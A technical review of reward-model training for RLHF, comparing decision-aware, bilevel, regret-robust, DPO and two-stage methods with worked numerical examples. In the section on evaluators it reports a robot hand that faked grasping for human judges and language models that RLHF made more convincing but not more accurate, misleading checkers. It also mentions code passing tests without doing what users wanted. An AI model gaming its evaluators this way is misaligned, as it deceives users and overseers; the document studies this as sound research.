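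Huang and colleagues tested R2M with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, adding R2M raised the win rate from 26.0% to 31.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 30.2% to 38.2% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Retraining the scoring layer without the hidden states raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rates to only 27.0% and 31.8%, and lowered the rate on summaries to 66.9%. Most of the gain therefore depended on the extra information in the hidden states.

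R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the smaller language model and to 78.6% with the larger. Decision-aware training proposes giving up predictive accuracy for better behavior, so these results are not an example of that trade-off.

R2M uses no new human labels during this retraining. For each prompt, it labels the answer the reward model scored highest as the winner and the one it scored lowest as the loser. This can sharpen judgments the reward model already gets right, but it cannot detect judgments that people would reverse. In the 60/40 case, where the majority slightly prefers A and the minority strongly prefers B, the fitted reward of A is 0.41 higher than B's, so R2M would label A the winner every time and widen the gap.

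*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that does learn from new preference feedback during training. In an experiment that trained small four-layer language models to write tweets with positive sentiment, it performed substantially better than standard RLHF. The paper attributes this to standard RLHF ignoring how reward training and policy training affect each other. But standard RLHF also trained its reward model only on text from the initial language model, so the bilevel algorithm's newer data could account for part of the gap.

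### What judges the induced policy

A shop can work out what any order would have cost, even one it never placed. Suppose demand on three days was 8, 12 and 10, each unsold unit costs 1 and each missed sale costs 5. Ordering 11 units a day would have left four units unsold and missed one sale, for a total of 9. Ordering 12 would have left six unsold and missed none, for a total of 6. The calculation works because the shop knows its costs and its orders don't affect demand. If it recorded only its sales, it would not know how many it had missed on days when it sold out.

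Reward model developers are in a worse position than even that shop. An annotator's label doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was, and it gives no information about answers the annotator didn't see. When an updated policy gives a new answer, developers have no cost formula to apply to it.

The bilevel methods for RLHF therefore use a different outer objective. Shen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Saxena and colleagues choose the reward model that best predicts human preferences between answers drawn from the induced policy. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) does the same with rankings of several answers, using a generalization of the Bradley–Terry model.

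| Work | What judges the induced policy | Measures true value? |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Food eaten in simulated lifetimes | Yes |
| Sorg and colleagues | Worms eaten per step | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues | The task's main reward | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues, reward shaping | The original task's reward | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues, RLHF | Likelihood of preferences between the policy's answers | No |
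| Yang and colleagues, RLHF | The same | No |
| Saxena and colleagues, RLHF | The same | No |
| *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* | Likelihood of rankings of the policy's answers | No |

A bilevel method whose outer objective is a likelihood still trains for prediction, only on different answers. Shen and colleagues point out that when a language model gives a single answer and training includes a KL penalty, substituting the formula for the policy into the outer loss gives the loss of direct preference optimization, except that the answers come from the current policy rather than a fixed dataset.

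Using the likelihood this way can do harm even when the reward model is correctly specified. The gradient in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* has two parts. One changes the scores to fit the labels better. The other makes the policy less likely to produce sets of answers whose labels are hard to predict, including sets that can be hard to rank because every answer is good.

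Suppose π_ref gives a good answer, worth 2, and a bad one, worth 0, equally often, and β is 1. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the true difference of 2, and the induced policy then gives the good answer 88% of the time. Suppose the difference is instead chosen to minimize the average log loss on pairs drawn independently from the induced policy. When both draws are the same answer, the label is equally likely to go either way and the loss is 0.693, whatever the reward model. When they differ, the label is easier to predict, so the average loss can be lowered by giving the bad answer more often, which makes more pairs contain one of each. The loss is lowest at a difference of about 1.1, where the policy gives the good answer only 75% of the time and its average value falls from 1.76 to 1.5.

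Developers could leave out the second part of the gradient, but the method then becomes ordinary refitting on fresh comparisons. They could instead exclude pairs of identical answers. That solves this two-answer case but not the general one, because a comparison between two different answers of equal value is as hard to predict as one between two copies of the same answer.

In the 60/40 case, B is worth more on average because the minority cares more, but the votes don't record how much people care. Refitting to the same votes or reweighting them still favors A, because A gets 60% of the votes however often the policy produces the pair. Judging finished policies by the same kind of vote doesn't help either, since a policy that always returns A beats one that always returns B by 60% to 40%.

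Premise 3 requires reward learning to meet the conditions of premise 2, including an outer objective that measures true value. The RLHF methods in the table don't have such an objective, so the guarantee of premise 2 doesn't apply to them. They may still do well for other reasons, such as fresher data.

### Where a better outer objective could come from

Suppose developers asked the 60/40 voters how strongly they prefer each answer, and everyone reported this accurately on a common scale. The average would now favor B by 0.6. Decision-aware training with these ratings as its outer objective would choose B, and so would prediction training that fits a reward model to the ratings by least squares. The ratings correct the mistake, and the training method matters only if the reward model is too inflexible to fit them. This applies to any outer objective that assigns a value to single answers.

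The most direct candidate for a measure of true value is human evaluation of finished behavior. Developers would train a policy against each reward model and have people judge the results. Small differences take many judgments to detect. If people prefer one policy's answers 52% of the time, developers need about 4,900 comparisons for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 rewards in simulation, and testing that many with human judges would take about 265 million judgments. Comparing five candidate reward models with the current one would take about 24,500, which a large developer could collect. But the developer would only be choosing among reward models trained in other ways, and could recover no more of the method gap than the best of the five does.

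Evaluators also have blind spots, and optimization exploits them. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object using people's judgments of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it were grasping. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check each answer from a language model, using answers from before and after RLHF. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems.

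In both cases the policy was trained with a learned reward model, so some of the errors it exploited may have been the reward model's rather than the people's. But in Wen and colleagues' study, the people accepted the wrong answers when they checked them, so a decision-aware method that used their verdicts as its outer objective would have counted the change as progress. Suppose evaluators rate a plain correct answer 2 and a confident wrong one 3. A reward model too crude to detect confidence might leave the policy with the correct answer. Training the reward model for the evaluators' approval would remove that accidental protection, because the confident wrong answer earns more approval.

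Delayed outcomes are harder to fake, so whether a student passes an exam is better evidence about a tutor's explanations than whether the student liked them. Singh and colleagues' agents got nothing to eat for 10,000 steps, but the search still found a reward that prepared them for eating later, because a simulated lifetime takes little time to run. With real people, an outcome that takes a month to observe allows at most twelve outer updates a year if each update has to wait for the last. Each update also needs many students, because many other things affect whether a student passes. Delayed outcomes are still the information best suited to decision-aware training, because they result from a whole course of behavior and developers can't easily turn them into labels for single answers to add to the comparison data.

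Tasks that a program can check come closest to the shop's situation. A checker can grade any answer to a mathematics problem, even a new one, so developers can calculate V for any policy. But they can then use the checker as the reward instead of a reward model. A learned reward could still help if correct answers are so rare that the policy seldom gets any signal, which is the problem Gupta and colleagues' hints address. For programming, the checker is often a set of tests, and code can pass them without doing what the user wanted. Developers also depend most on reward models for things like tone, tact and advice, where checkers are least available. They might train a reward model for its effect on checkable tasks and use it on the others, but they would be relying on its advantage carrying over to different decisions.

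### Keeping the fitted reward and hedging the decision

Developers who lack a measure of true value can keep the prediction-trained reward model and make the policy less dependent on it. Wang and colleagues do this by considering every set of scores that differs from the fitted ones by at most ρ in total across all the responses to a prompt. The larger ρ is, the less the policy depends on the reward model.

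Standard robust optimization chooses the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these cases. The worst case takes the whole of ρ off the response that the policy gives most often, so the policy maximizes

average fitted score − ρ · (the largest probability it gives any response).

This penalty treats good and bad responses alike, so the policy can always reduce it by spreading probability more evenly across responses. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the worst-case *regret*. For each possible set of scores, regret is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for those scores. A terrible response is rarely the best one under any plausible scores, so producing it more often does little to reduce the worst-case regret.

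The difference shows up with three responses whose fitted scores are 2, 1.8 and 0. The table gives the probability of each under the two methods:

| ρ | Highest worst-case value | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 60%, 40%, 0% |
| 4 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 52%, 47%, 2% |

With ρ = 4, standard robust optimization gives the worst-scoring response a third of the time, while the regret-robust policy splits nearly all its answers between the two high-scoring responses. Wang and colleagues prove that if the fitted scores rank the responses correctly, the regret-robust policy has at least as much true value as the standard robust one.

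A language model has too many possible responses for an exact solution, so Wang and colleagues turn the hedge into a bonus added to the reward. The bonus depends on r̂(y) − ρπ(y), where r̂ is the fitted score, and is largest for responses with a high score and a low probability. They also let ρ grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the reward model becomes less reliable.

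They tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. A small reward model supplied the training reward, and a larger one that played no part in policy updates stood in for true value, the "gold" reward. The two agreed on 85.7% of pairs. As training went on, the gold reward rose and then fell, and its peak gives each method's best result:

| Method | Peak gold reward (gain over the initial policy) |
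|---|---|
| Regret-robust, with ρ growing | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Standard robust optimization | 0.79 |

PPO is proximal policy optimization, and GRPO is a variant that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. The other safeguards in the comparison all peaked below plain PPO. They included averaging several reward models (0.94) and a simpler version of the regret-robust method (1.17), which gave the whole bonus to one sampled response. So it is easy to hedge too much against reward errors, and the best method's advantage depends on details of Wang and colleagues' implementation. These figures are averages over five runs with small models.

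Hedging can lower regret, but it can't replace missing information. In the 60/40 case with ρ = 1, the regret-robust policy returns A 70% of the time, and its regret falls from 0.6 to 0.42. As ρ grows, the share of A approaches 50% and the regret approaches 0.3, but the policy never returns B more often than A, because A's fitted score is still higher.

Hedging also needs some measure of true value. Wang and colleagues set the starting value of ρ by comparing the small reward model's scores with the gold model's on a sample of prompts, and they used the gold model to tune the remaining settings. A developer without a gold model would need human judgments to set these numbers and to tell when the policy's true value had peaked. But a flawed measure gives the optimizer much less to exploit in hedging than in decision-aware training, because hedging uses the measure to set only a few numbers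 rather than every parameter of the reward model.

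## Two-stage RLHF and direct preference optimization under misspecification

In two-stage RLHF, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then optimize the language model against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the language model itself to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Within preference learning, the comparison between these two methods is the closest parallel to the one between fit-then-optimize and integrated training. The parallel is imperfect because DPO still selects its parameters by likelihood.

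### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO starts from the policy that solves the KL-penalized problem, π(y | q) = π_ref(y | q) · exp(r(q, y)/β) / Z(q). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(q, y) = β log( π(y | q) / π_ref(y | q) ) + β log Z(q).

Every policy is therefore the best response to some reward function, and this equation says which one. Computing Z(q) would require a sum over all possible responses, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is the *implicit reward*,

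r̂_θ(q, y) = β log( π_θ(y | q) / π_ref(y | q) ),

where θ now stands for the language model's own parameters. DPO chooses the θ that maximizes the average of log σ( r̂_θ(q, y⁺) − r̂_θ(q, y⁻) ) over the comparisons.

Suppose β = 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The implicit rewards differ by 0.5 × ln 4 ≈ 0.69, which predicts that 67% of people prefer the first answer. If 80% actually prefer it, DPO keeps raising the odds of the first answer over the second until they are 16 times their original value, instead of 4.

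DPO's loss does not include true value, so DPO is not decision-aware training in the strict sense. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that with unlimited data, DPO finds the implicit reward closest to the true one in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Maximum likelihood fits a separate reward model in the same way. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses the implicit reward in a bilevel version of RLHF, which avoids second derivatives, but its loss is still a likelihood.

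### Which class is too small

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimization, assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under these assumptions, the set of reward functions that the reward model can express can be misspecified, and so can the set of policies that the language model can express (the decision class, which they call the policy class). Their measure of value includes the KL penalty.

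One of their constructions shows most of the cases. A prompt has three possible responses. Two are good and worth 1, and the third is bad and worth 0. The bad response's features lie exactly halfway between those of the good ones, so any function that is linear in the features must score it halfway between them. A linear reward model can't rate both good responses above the bad one. A policy whose implicit reward is linear has the same limitation. With a uniform π_ref and β = 0.1, the values work out as follows:

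| What is restricted to linear functions | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The reward model | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| The policy | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Two-stage RLHF and DPO perform equally well when neither the reward model nor the policy is restricted. The reward model recovers the true reward up to a constant, and optimizing it gives the best policy. That policy's implicit reward is also the true reward, so the policy maximizes DPO's likelihood too.

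If the reward model is too weak but the policy model is not, DPO does at least as well as two-stage RLHF, because it never uses the reward model and still finds the best policy. In the example, people prefer each good response to the bad one 73% of the time. A linear reward model that scores one good response above the bad one must score the other below it. The two sets of comparisons therefore push the model equally in opposite directions, and the likelihood is highest when all three scores are equal. Optimizing this constant reward leaves the policy at π_ref, which gives the bad response a third of the time.

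If the policy class is too limited but the reward model is not, two-stage RLHF does at least as well as DPO. It learns the true reward, then picks the policy with the highest value among those the language model can express. That policy commits to one of the two good responses and almost never gives the other two responses. The ideal policy splits its answers between both good responses, so the chosen policy incurs a larger KL penalty and has a value of 0.89 instead of 0.96. DPO chooses from the same policies by likelihood, so the opposing comparisons keep it at π_ref. Judging policies by their true value works better here, and two-stage RLHF can do so because its separate reward model is exact.

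When two-stage RLHF and DPO are restricted in the same way, they fit the same functions to the same labels by the same criterion, so they produce the same policy. Decision-aware training would produce a different policy, because it would choose the linear reward model for the value of the policy it induces. That policy would strongly favor one good response and reach a value of 0.89. The method gap is therefore 0.22, and using DPO instead of two-stage RLHF does not reduce it.

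If the reward and policy classes are both misspecified and one is larger than the other, either two-stage RLHF or DPO can perform better. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the reward class contains a single function that happens to favor a good response, so two-stage RLHF beats DPO with a more flexible policy class by luck. In another, adding a better-fitting function to the reward class makes two-stage RLHF worse than DPO, because the fitted rewards are twice as large as they should be and the policy moves too far. This second example proves that the order can reverse, but the difference in value is only about 0.000005, too small to show that the reversal matters.

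Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be harder to get right than the reward model. A reward model has to score only the finished answer, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the best policy has to weigh each token by what could follow it. The value of an opening is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the ways π_ref might finish the answer. Suppose β = 0.1 and one opening always leads to a reward of 0.7, while another leads to a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second opening has a value of 0.77, so the best policy favors it and steers toward the high-reward ending later. If π_ref reached that ending only 1% of the time, the value would be 0.54 and the policy should favor the first opening. The policy therefore has to represent how π_ref tends to finish an answer as well as the reward. This fits the practice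 of pairing a small reward model with a large policy, as OpenAI did in 2022 with models of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

### When DPO lowers the average reward

A weak policy class can prevent DPO from improving the policy, or even cause DPO to make it worse. Gopalan and colleagues construct an example where DPO makes the policy worse despite unlimited and perfectly Bradley–Terry data. Three responses are worth 2, 3 and 1, and π_ref gives each a third of the time. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the best response more likely only by making the second-best less likely.

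If nearly all the comparisons are between the responses with rewards 2 and 1, DPO raises θ to reproduce that preference. With β = 1, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If nearly all the comparisons are between the responses with rewards 2 and 3, the probability of the best response rises to 51% and the average reward to 2.20. Whether DPO raises or lowers the average reward therefore depends on which pairs are labeled. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot lower the average reward, because it can always leave the policy unchanged.

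Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable amount to the implicit reward of each training response. A penalty keeps these amounts close to combinations that would not change the policy RLHF chooses. AuxDPO still maximizes likelihood, but it shifts the misfit to where it has little effect on behavior. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The model answered 25.4% of questions correctly before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, the scores were 46.6% for DPO and 52.0% for AuxDPO. Correct answers to exam questions are only one part of what people value in a response, but these differences are large for a method that doesn't change the preference labels.

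### Online DPO and the gradient of true value

Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, while online DPO repeatedly samples new pairs of answers, often from the current policy, and collects labels for them. Online DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and two-stage RLHF when the reward and policy classes are equally limited.

To prove this, Shi and colleagues keep the three responses and their linear restriction but make the responses worth 24, 12 and 0. They set β to 1 and cap the odds between the two better responses at e⁴, or about 55. Ordinary DPO stops short of this cap because the second-best response nearly always beats the worst one, and those comparisons count as much as any others. The resulting policy gives the best response 59% of the time and has a value of 15.6. In online DPO, those comparisons become rarer as the policy gives the best response more often, so they have less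 influence. The policy reaches the cap, where it gives the best response 87% of the time and has a value of 20.3.

With the right choice of pairs, online DPO also comes close to decision-aware training. Write Δr* for the true difference in reward between two responses and Δr̂ for the implicit one. The gradient of true value averages, over pairs drawn from the current policy, a term proportional to

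Δr* − Δr̂.

The gradient of the likelihood has the same form, except that this factor becomes

σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr̂) ≈ σ′(Δr̂) · (Δr* − Δr̂),

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic curve. The slope is small for lopsided pairs, so likelihood training gives them too little weight. Sampling each pair in proportion to π(y)π(y′)/σ′(Δr̂) would cancel the slope and leave the gradient of true value.

A sampler called PILAF does this without calculating a weight for every pair. It relies on the identity

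1/σ′(z) = 2 + e^z + e^(−z),

which equals 4 for an even pair and about 57 for a pair whose implicit rewards differ by 4. The constant 2 corresponds to drawing both responses from the current policy. For the exponential terms, PILAF draws one response from a policy proportional to π^(1+β) · π_ref^(−β), which exaggerates what training has changed, and the other from one proportional to π^(1−β) · π_ref^β, which partly undoes it. Mixing the two kinds of draw in the right ratio gives the required weights.

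The approximation holds only while the implicit rewards are nearly right. Shi and colleagues bound how far it can distort a pair's contribution. If true rewards span 1 point and the implicit differences are off by at most 0.1, the distortion is at most 5%. If rewards span 4 points and the errors reach 1, the bound is over 1,400%, which is too loose to be useful. A badly misspecified policy class produces large errors, so the guarantee is weakest where decision-aware training would help most.

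PILAF can fail completely when the policy is too weak. In another version of the three-response case, the good responses are worth 12 each and β is again 1. Two-stage RLHF reaches a value of 9.9, while both ordinary DPO and online DPO with PILAF stay at the uniform policy, which has a value of 8.0.

The result also requires that the log-odds of a label preferring one response to another equal the difference in their true values. In the 60/40 case, most votes favor A although B is worth more on average, so online DPO would follow the gradient of the wrong value no matter how it sampled its pairs.

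### Limited data

With finite data, two-stage RLHF can have an advantage even if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy. Suppose a response has d features and only k of them affect the reward. Fitting a reward that uses few features then takes far less data than estimating all d weights. DPO can't easily exploit this sparsity because the optimal policy depends on π_ref as well as the reward, so it may depend on every feature.

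Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses. With n comparisons, a reward model restricted to k active features out of d has a squared error in reward differences of order k·log d/n. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, whatever estimator developers use. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is about 14 times as large when d = 1,000 and k = 10.

The theorem's estimator is impractical because finding the best k features directly requires searching every possible set, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. For a method that is feasible to compute, the paper guarantees only an error of order √(k·log d/n). The lower bound for DPO applies once n is at least of order d², and at that size the feasible method's guarantee is no smaller than d/n. The paper therefore proves an advantage only for the impractical estimator, although the practical one may do better than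 its guarantee. Real rewards may also be less sparse than this example. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Yao and colleagues (2025) that effective reward models used 4.2–7.5% of their features. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the factor of 14 to between 2 and 3.5.

### Experiments with small language models

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They used another GPT-2 model, trained to score harmlessness, as the measure of true value. They used 10,000 prompts for training and 2,000 for evaluation, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its output layer, and the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks.

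The results matched the theory in direction. Two-stage RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak or when both were. Shi and colleagues attribute the last result to the reward model being more limited than the policy. They also multiplied the true rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and two-stage RLHF's lead grew with the scale. This would be expected if larger rewards make online DPO's approximation to the gradient of true value less accurate.

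Online DPO's win over a weak reward model is harder to interpret. Online DPO got exact preference probabilities from the harmlessness model for its new answers, while the weak reward model learned from an existing dataset. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better labels.

In a separate test, the two methods learned a reward from datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. An ordinary reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer, both in judging which answer is better and in judging which is safer.

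Shi and colleagues see a similar pattern in larger studies by other groups. The original DPO paper found that DPO outperformed reinforcement learning with a weak reward model, and Ivison and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning with a good reward model outperformed DPO. None of these studies included a reward model trained for the behavior it induces.

### When people do not choose as Bradley–Terry assumes

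The comparisons so far vary what the models can express but assume the choice model is true. A false choice model by itself favors neither method. The proof that equally flexible classes lead to a tie doesn't assume that people follow Bradley–Terry. Both methods fit the same functions to the labels by the same likelihood, whatever the labels are. In the 60/40 case with β = 1 and a π_ref that gives A and B equally often, two-stage RLHF and DPO both give A 60% of the time. The policy with the highest value would give A 35% of the time.

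The same applies to preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, a, b, c and d, in which b beats d in 98% of comparisons, d beats c in 94%, and c beats b in 64%. The average log-odds favor a and b over c and d, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards favor c and d. DPO with a flexible enough policy would fit the same rewards. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) also warns that a false Bradley–Terry assumption can hurt both two-stage RLHF and DPO.

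One analysis, Guo's *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims that two-stage RLHF outperforms DPO under misspecification. It measures misspecification by γ, the largest gap between the true preference rates and the closest Bradley–Terry ones. Guo proves that DPO's loss is at least order γ and two-stage RLHF's is at most order γ², provided that the reward class contains a function within order γ² of the truth. In simulations with 500 items and γ = 0.1, the expected reward was 0.872 for two-stage RLHF and 0.821 for DPO. At γ = 0 the two were almost equal.

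The theorem is hard to reconcile with the tie. Even if a reward class contains an accurate function, maximum likelihood may not select it. Guo's proof shows this problem for DPO by replacing a fraction γ of the choices with coin flips. If two responses differ by 2 points and γ is 0.1, the better one is chosen 84% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted difference shrinks to 1.68. Fitting a separate reward model to the same choices with the same likelihood would also give 1.68. So the gap in the simulations may come from some other difference between the two methods as Guo implemented them.

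Other work relaxes the assumed choice model, also without training a separate reward model. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) assumes that the probability of preferring one response is an unknown increasing function of the difference in reward, not necessarily logistic. For each candidate policy, one of its methods fits the increasing curve that best predicts the observed choices from differences in implicit reward, then selects the policy whose curve predicts best. Because a change in the unknown curve can offset any rescaling of the rewards, the data don't determine how far the policy should move from π_ref. Developers set that distance with a limit on the KL divergence. The guarantees require the policy class to contain the best policy, so the approach addresses a misspecified choice curve but not a language model too weak to represent that policy.

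Developers could also leave the curve unknown when training a separate reward model, as econometricians have long done when estimating what consumers value. Leaving it unknown would not help in the 60/40 case under either method, because Kallus assumes that individual tastes scatter in the same way around every response's average value. Another safeguard is the method in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which converges to the right answer if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. Developers who know which policy produced the answers can therefore use it even if their choice model is false.

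### When skipping the separate fit helps

DPO, which skips fitting a separate reward model, is reliably favored under only one kind of misspecification, when the reward model is too weak to express the true reward but the language model is flexible enough to express the best policy. Developers could get the same benefit without DPO by using the language model's network as their reward model, because a language model that can express the best policy can also express the true reward through its implicit reward. With unlimited data, two-stage RLHF would then reach the same policy as DPO. DPO's advantage in this case therefore measures how much value developers lose by using a smaller reward model to save computation.

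## Whether the advantage survives a change of policy or optimizer

Decision-aware training finds the best reward model for one optimizer and one decision class, but developers seldom keep both fixed. They may, for example, score 8 samples per prompt this month and 16 the next. Written out in full, the parameters this method selects are

θ*(Π, Opt) = the θ with the lowest regret when Opt chooses from Π.

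Premise 2 guarantees that θ* does at least as well as the prediction-trained parameters only for that Π and that Opt.

### A different number of samples

In the four-response case, x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 have true values 1, 0, 2 and 0.8, and the reward model is r = θx. Prediction training makes θ positive, and decision-aware training for full maximization makes it negative. Suppose developers then switch to best-of-n sampling, drawing with replacement from a base policy that gives each response a quarter of the time. A positive θ now returns the highest x among the samples, and a negative θ returns the lowest. The chance that the highest x is k equals ((k + 1)/4)ⁿ − (k/4)ⁿ, and the chances for the lowest x mirror these. The average true values are:

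| Samples (n) | Positive θ | Negative θ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| 9 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 0.812 | 0.990 |
| Full maximization | 0.8 | 1 |

The prediction-trained model is better from n = 2 to n = 8. At n = 2 its lead is 0.18, nearly as large as the 0.2 it loses under full maximization. It does well there because two different samples form a random pair of responses, and random pairs are what the annotators compared. Averaged over the six possible pairs, a positive θ picks a response worth 1.07 and a negative θ picks one worth 0.83. With many samples, x = 0 and x = 3 are nearly always both present, so the choice comes down to those two. (From n = 7 to n = 10, a model with θ = 0, which scores all responses equally and so picks one at random, beats both with 0.95.)

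A new decision class can do more damage. If a new language model can give only x = 1 or x = 2, full maximization leads to x = 2, worth 2, with a positive θ and to x = 1, worth 0, with a negative θ. The negative θ's gain of 0.2 becomes a loss of 2, so a developer who expected this change with more than 9% probability would do better with the prediction-trained model. Other changes favor the negative θ. For example, if only x = 2 and x = 3 are available, a negative θ leads to x = 2 and a positive θ to x = 3.

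A more flexible reward model helps prediction training here more than it helps decision-aware training. Suppose the model can score each of the four responses separately. Under full maximization, any scores that rank x = 2 first have zero regret, even if they rank the worthless x = 1 second. If the policy can later no longer produce x = 2, maximizing scores with that ranking selects x = 1. Maximum likelihood with enough comparisons recovers all four values, so maximizing its scores selects x = 0, the next best response. A prediction-trained model from a correctly specified family therefore transfers to every policy and optimizer, while a decision-aware one may be right only about the choices it was trained on.

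### Rewards that suit one learning setup

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long done a kind of decision-aware training by hand. They write a reward function, train an agent, look at how well it performs the task and revise the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the learning setup (the algorithm, its settings and the environment) then changes. They call a reward function *overfit* to some setups if another reward function does worse on those setups but better on average over the wider range of possible setups. In the four-response case, suppose developers will use the reward model equally often for best-of-2, best-of-4 and full maximization. The negative θ is then overfit to full maximization, because its average value is 0.89, compared with 0.97 for the positive θ.

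Booth and colleagues' test world is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers allowed nine values for each number and discarded combinations that plainly reward the wrong thing, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents with each one, repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates, and ranked the reward functions in every setting.

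The rankings had little in common, with Kendall's rank correlations between settings ranging from 0.04 to 0.12. At 0.12, a reward function that beats another in one setting also beats it in the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions written by human experts, and found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25. The best reward function differed in every comparison of settings and in five of the six comparisons of algorithms. In the sixth, the true score was the best reward for both algorithms.

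Noise explains some of the disagreement, since ten runs give only a rough score. The researchers singled out one reward function because its average score differed so much between two algorithms, at 232,055 with one and 107 with the other. When they ran it 30 more times, the gap shrank by about half but remained statistically significant.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for this task. The overfitting analysis covers the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had overfit, meaning that a reward function they had rejected did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because someone who tried four reward functions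 had nine chances to meet it, from three rejected functions and three algorithms.

More worryingly, 25 of the 30 reward functions submitted in the same study had the intended optimal policy when food and water were close together, but only 14 did when they were at opposite corners. One participant's reward for being hungry but not thirsty was so high that, if the food was far away, the best policy was never to eat. Testing only layouts with food and water close together would not have revealed this problem.

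Automated search has the same weakness. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a search over reward functions selected one that rewards an agent for relieving simulated needs. When the researchers retrained the agent with this reward and added an action that reset the needs without penalty, learning collapsed, and the agent did worse than one that learned from the task's own reward. The new action had enlarged the decision class, and the search had not tested the reward against such a shortcut.

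### A new language model

The evidence on language models is more recent and concerns reward models trained for prediction. Razin and colleagues trace the problem to *reward variance*, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary among the responses a policy is likely to give. Suppose a reward model scores one response 1 and another 0. If a language model gives both equally often, the variance is 0.25. If another language model gives one of them 99.9% of the time, the variance is about 0.001, and training gets little signal because nearly every sample has the same score.

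They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Other things being equal, the minimum time for the second language model is then 6.3 times as long, and the actual time may be longer. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is. Training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore be slower than training with one that ranks most pairs wrongly but clearly separates one good response from the rest.

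Razin and colleagues show that different language models need different reward models. Their proof uses two good responses, A and B. One reward model gives A a high score and everything else the same low score, and the other does the same for B. A language model that almost never produces A can take arbitrarily long to improve with the A-favoring reward model but improves quickly with the B-favoring one. The opposite holds for a language model that almost never produces B. The proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. It also concerns speed rather than the eventual result, but speed matters because developers often stop after a few passes through the data.

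In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using several reward models, and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true value. After one pass through the data, the gain in true value correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. The correlation with accuracy was negative partly because the researchers had built one reward model to be perfectly accurate while barely separating good responses from bad ones.

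They then tried four public reward models on several language models from two families, Pythia and Llama. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true value varied with the language model. The reward model with the lowest score on a standard accuracy benchmark had the highest variance for every language model. Training raised its scores the most, but true value did not rise to match. RewardBench 2, a later benchmark paper, also reported problems when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

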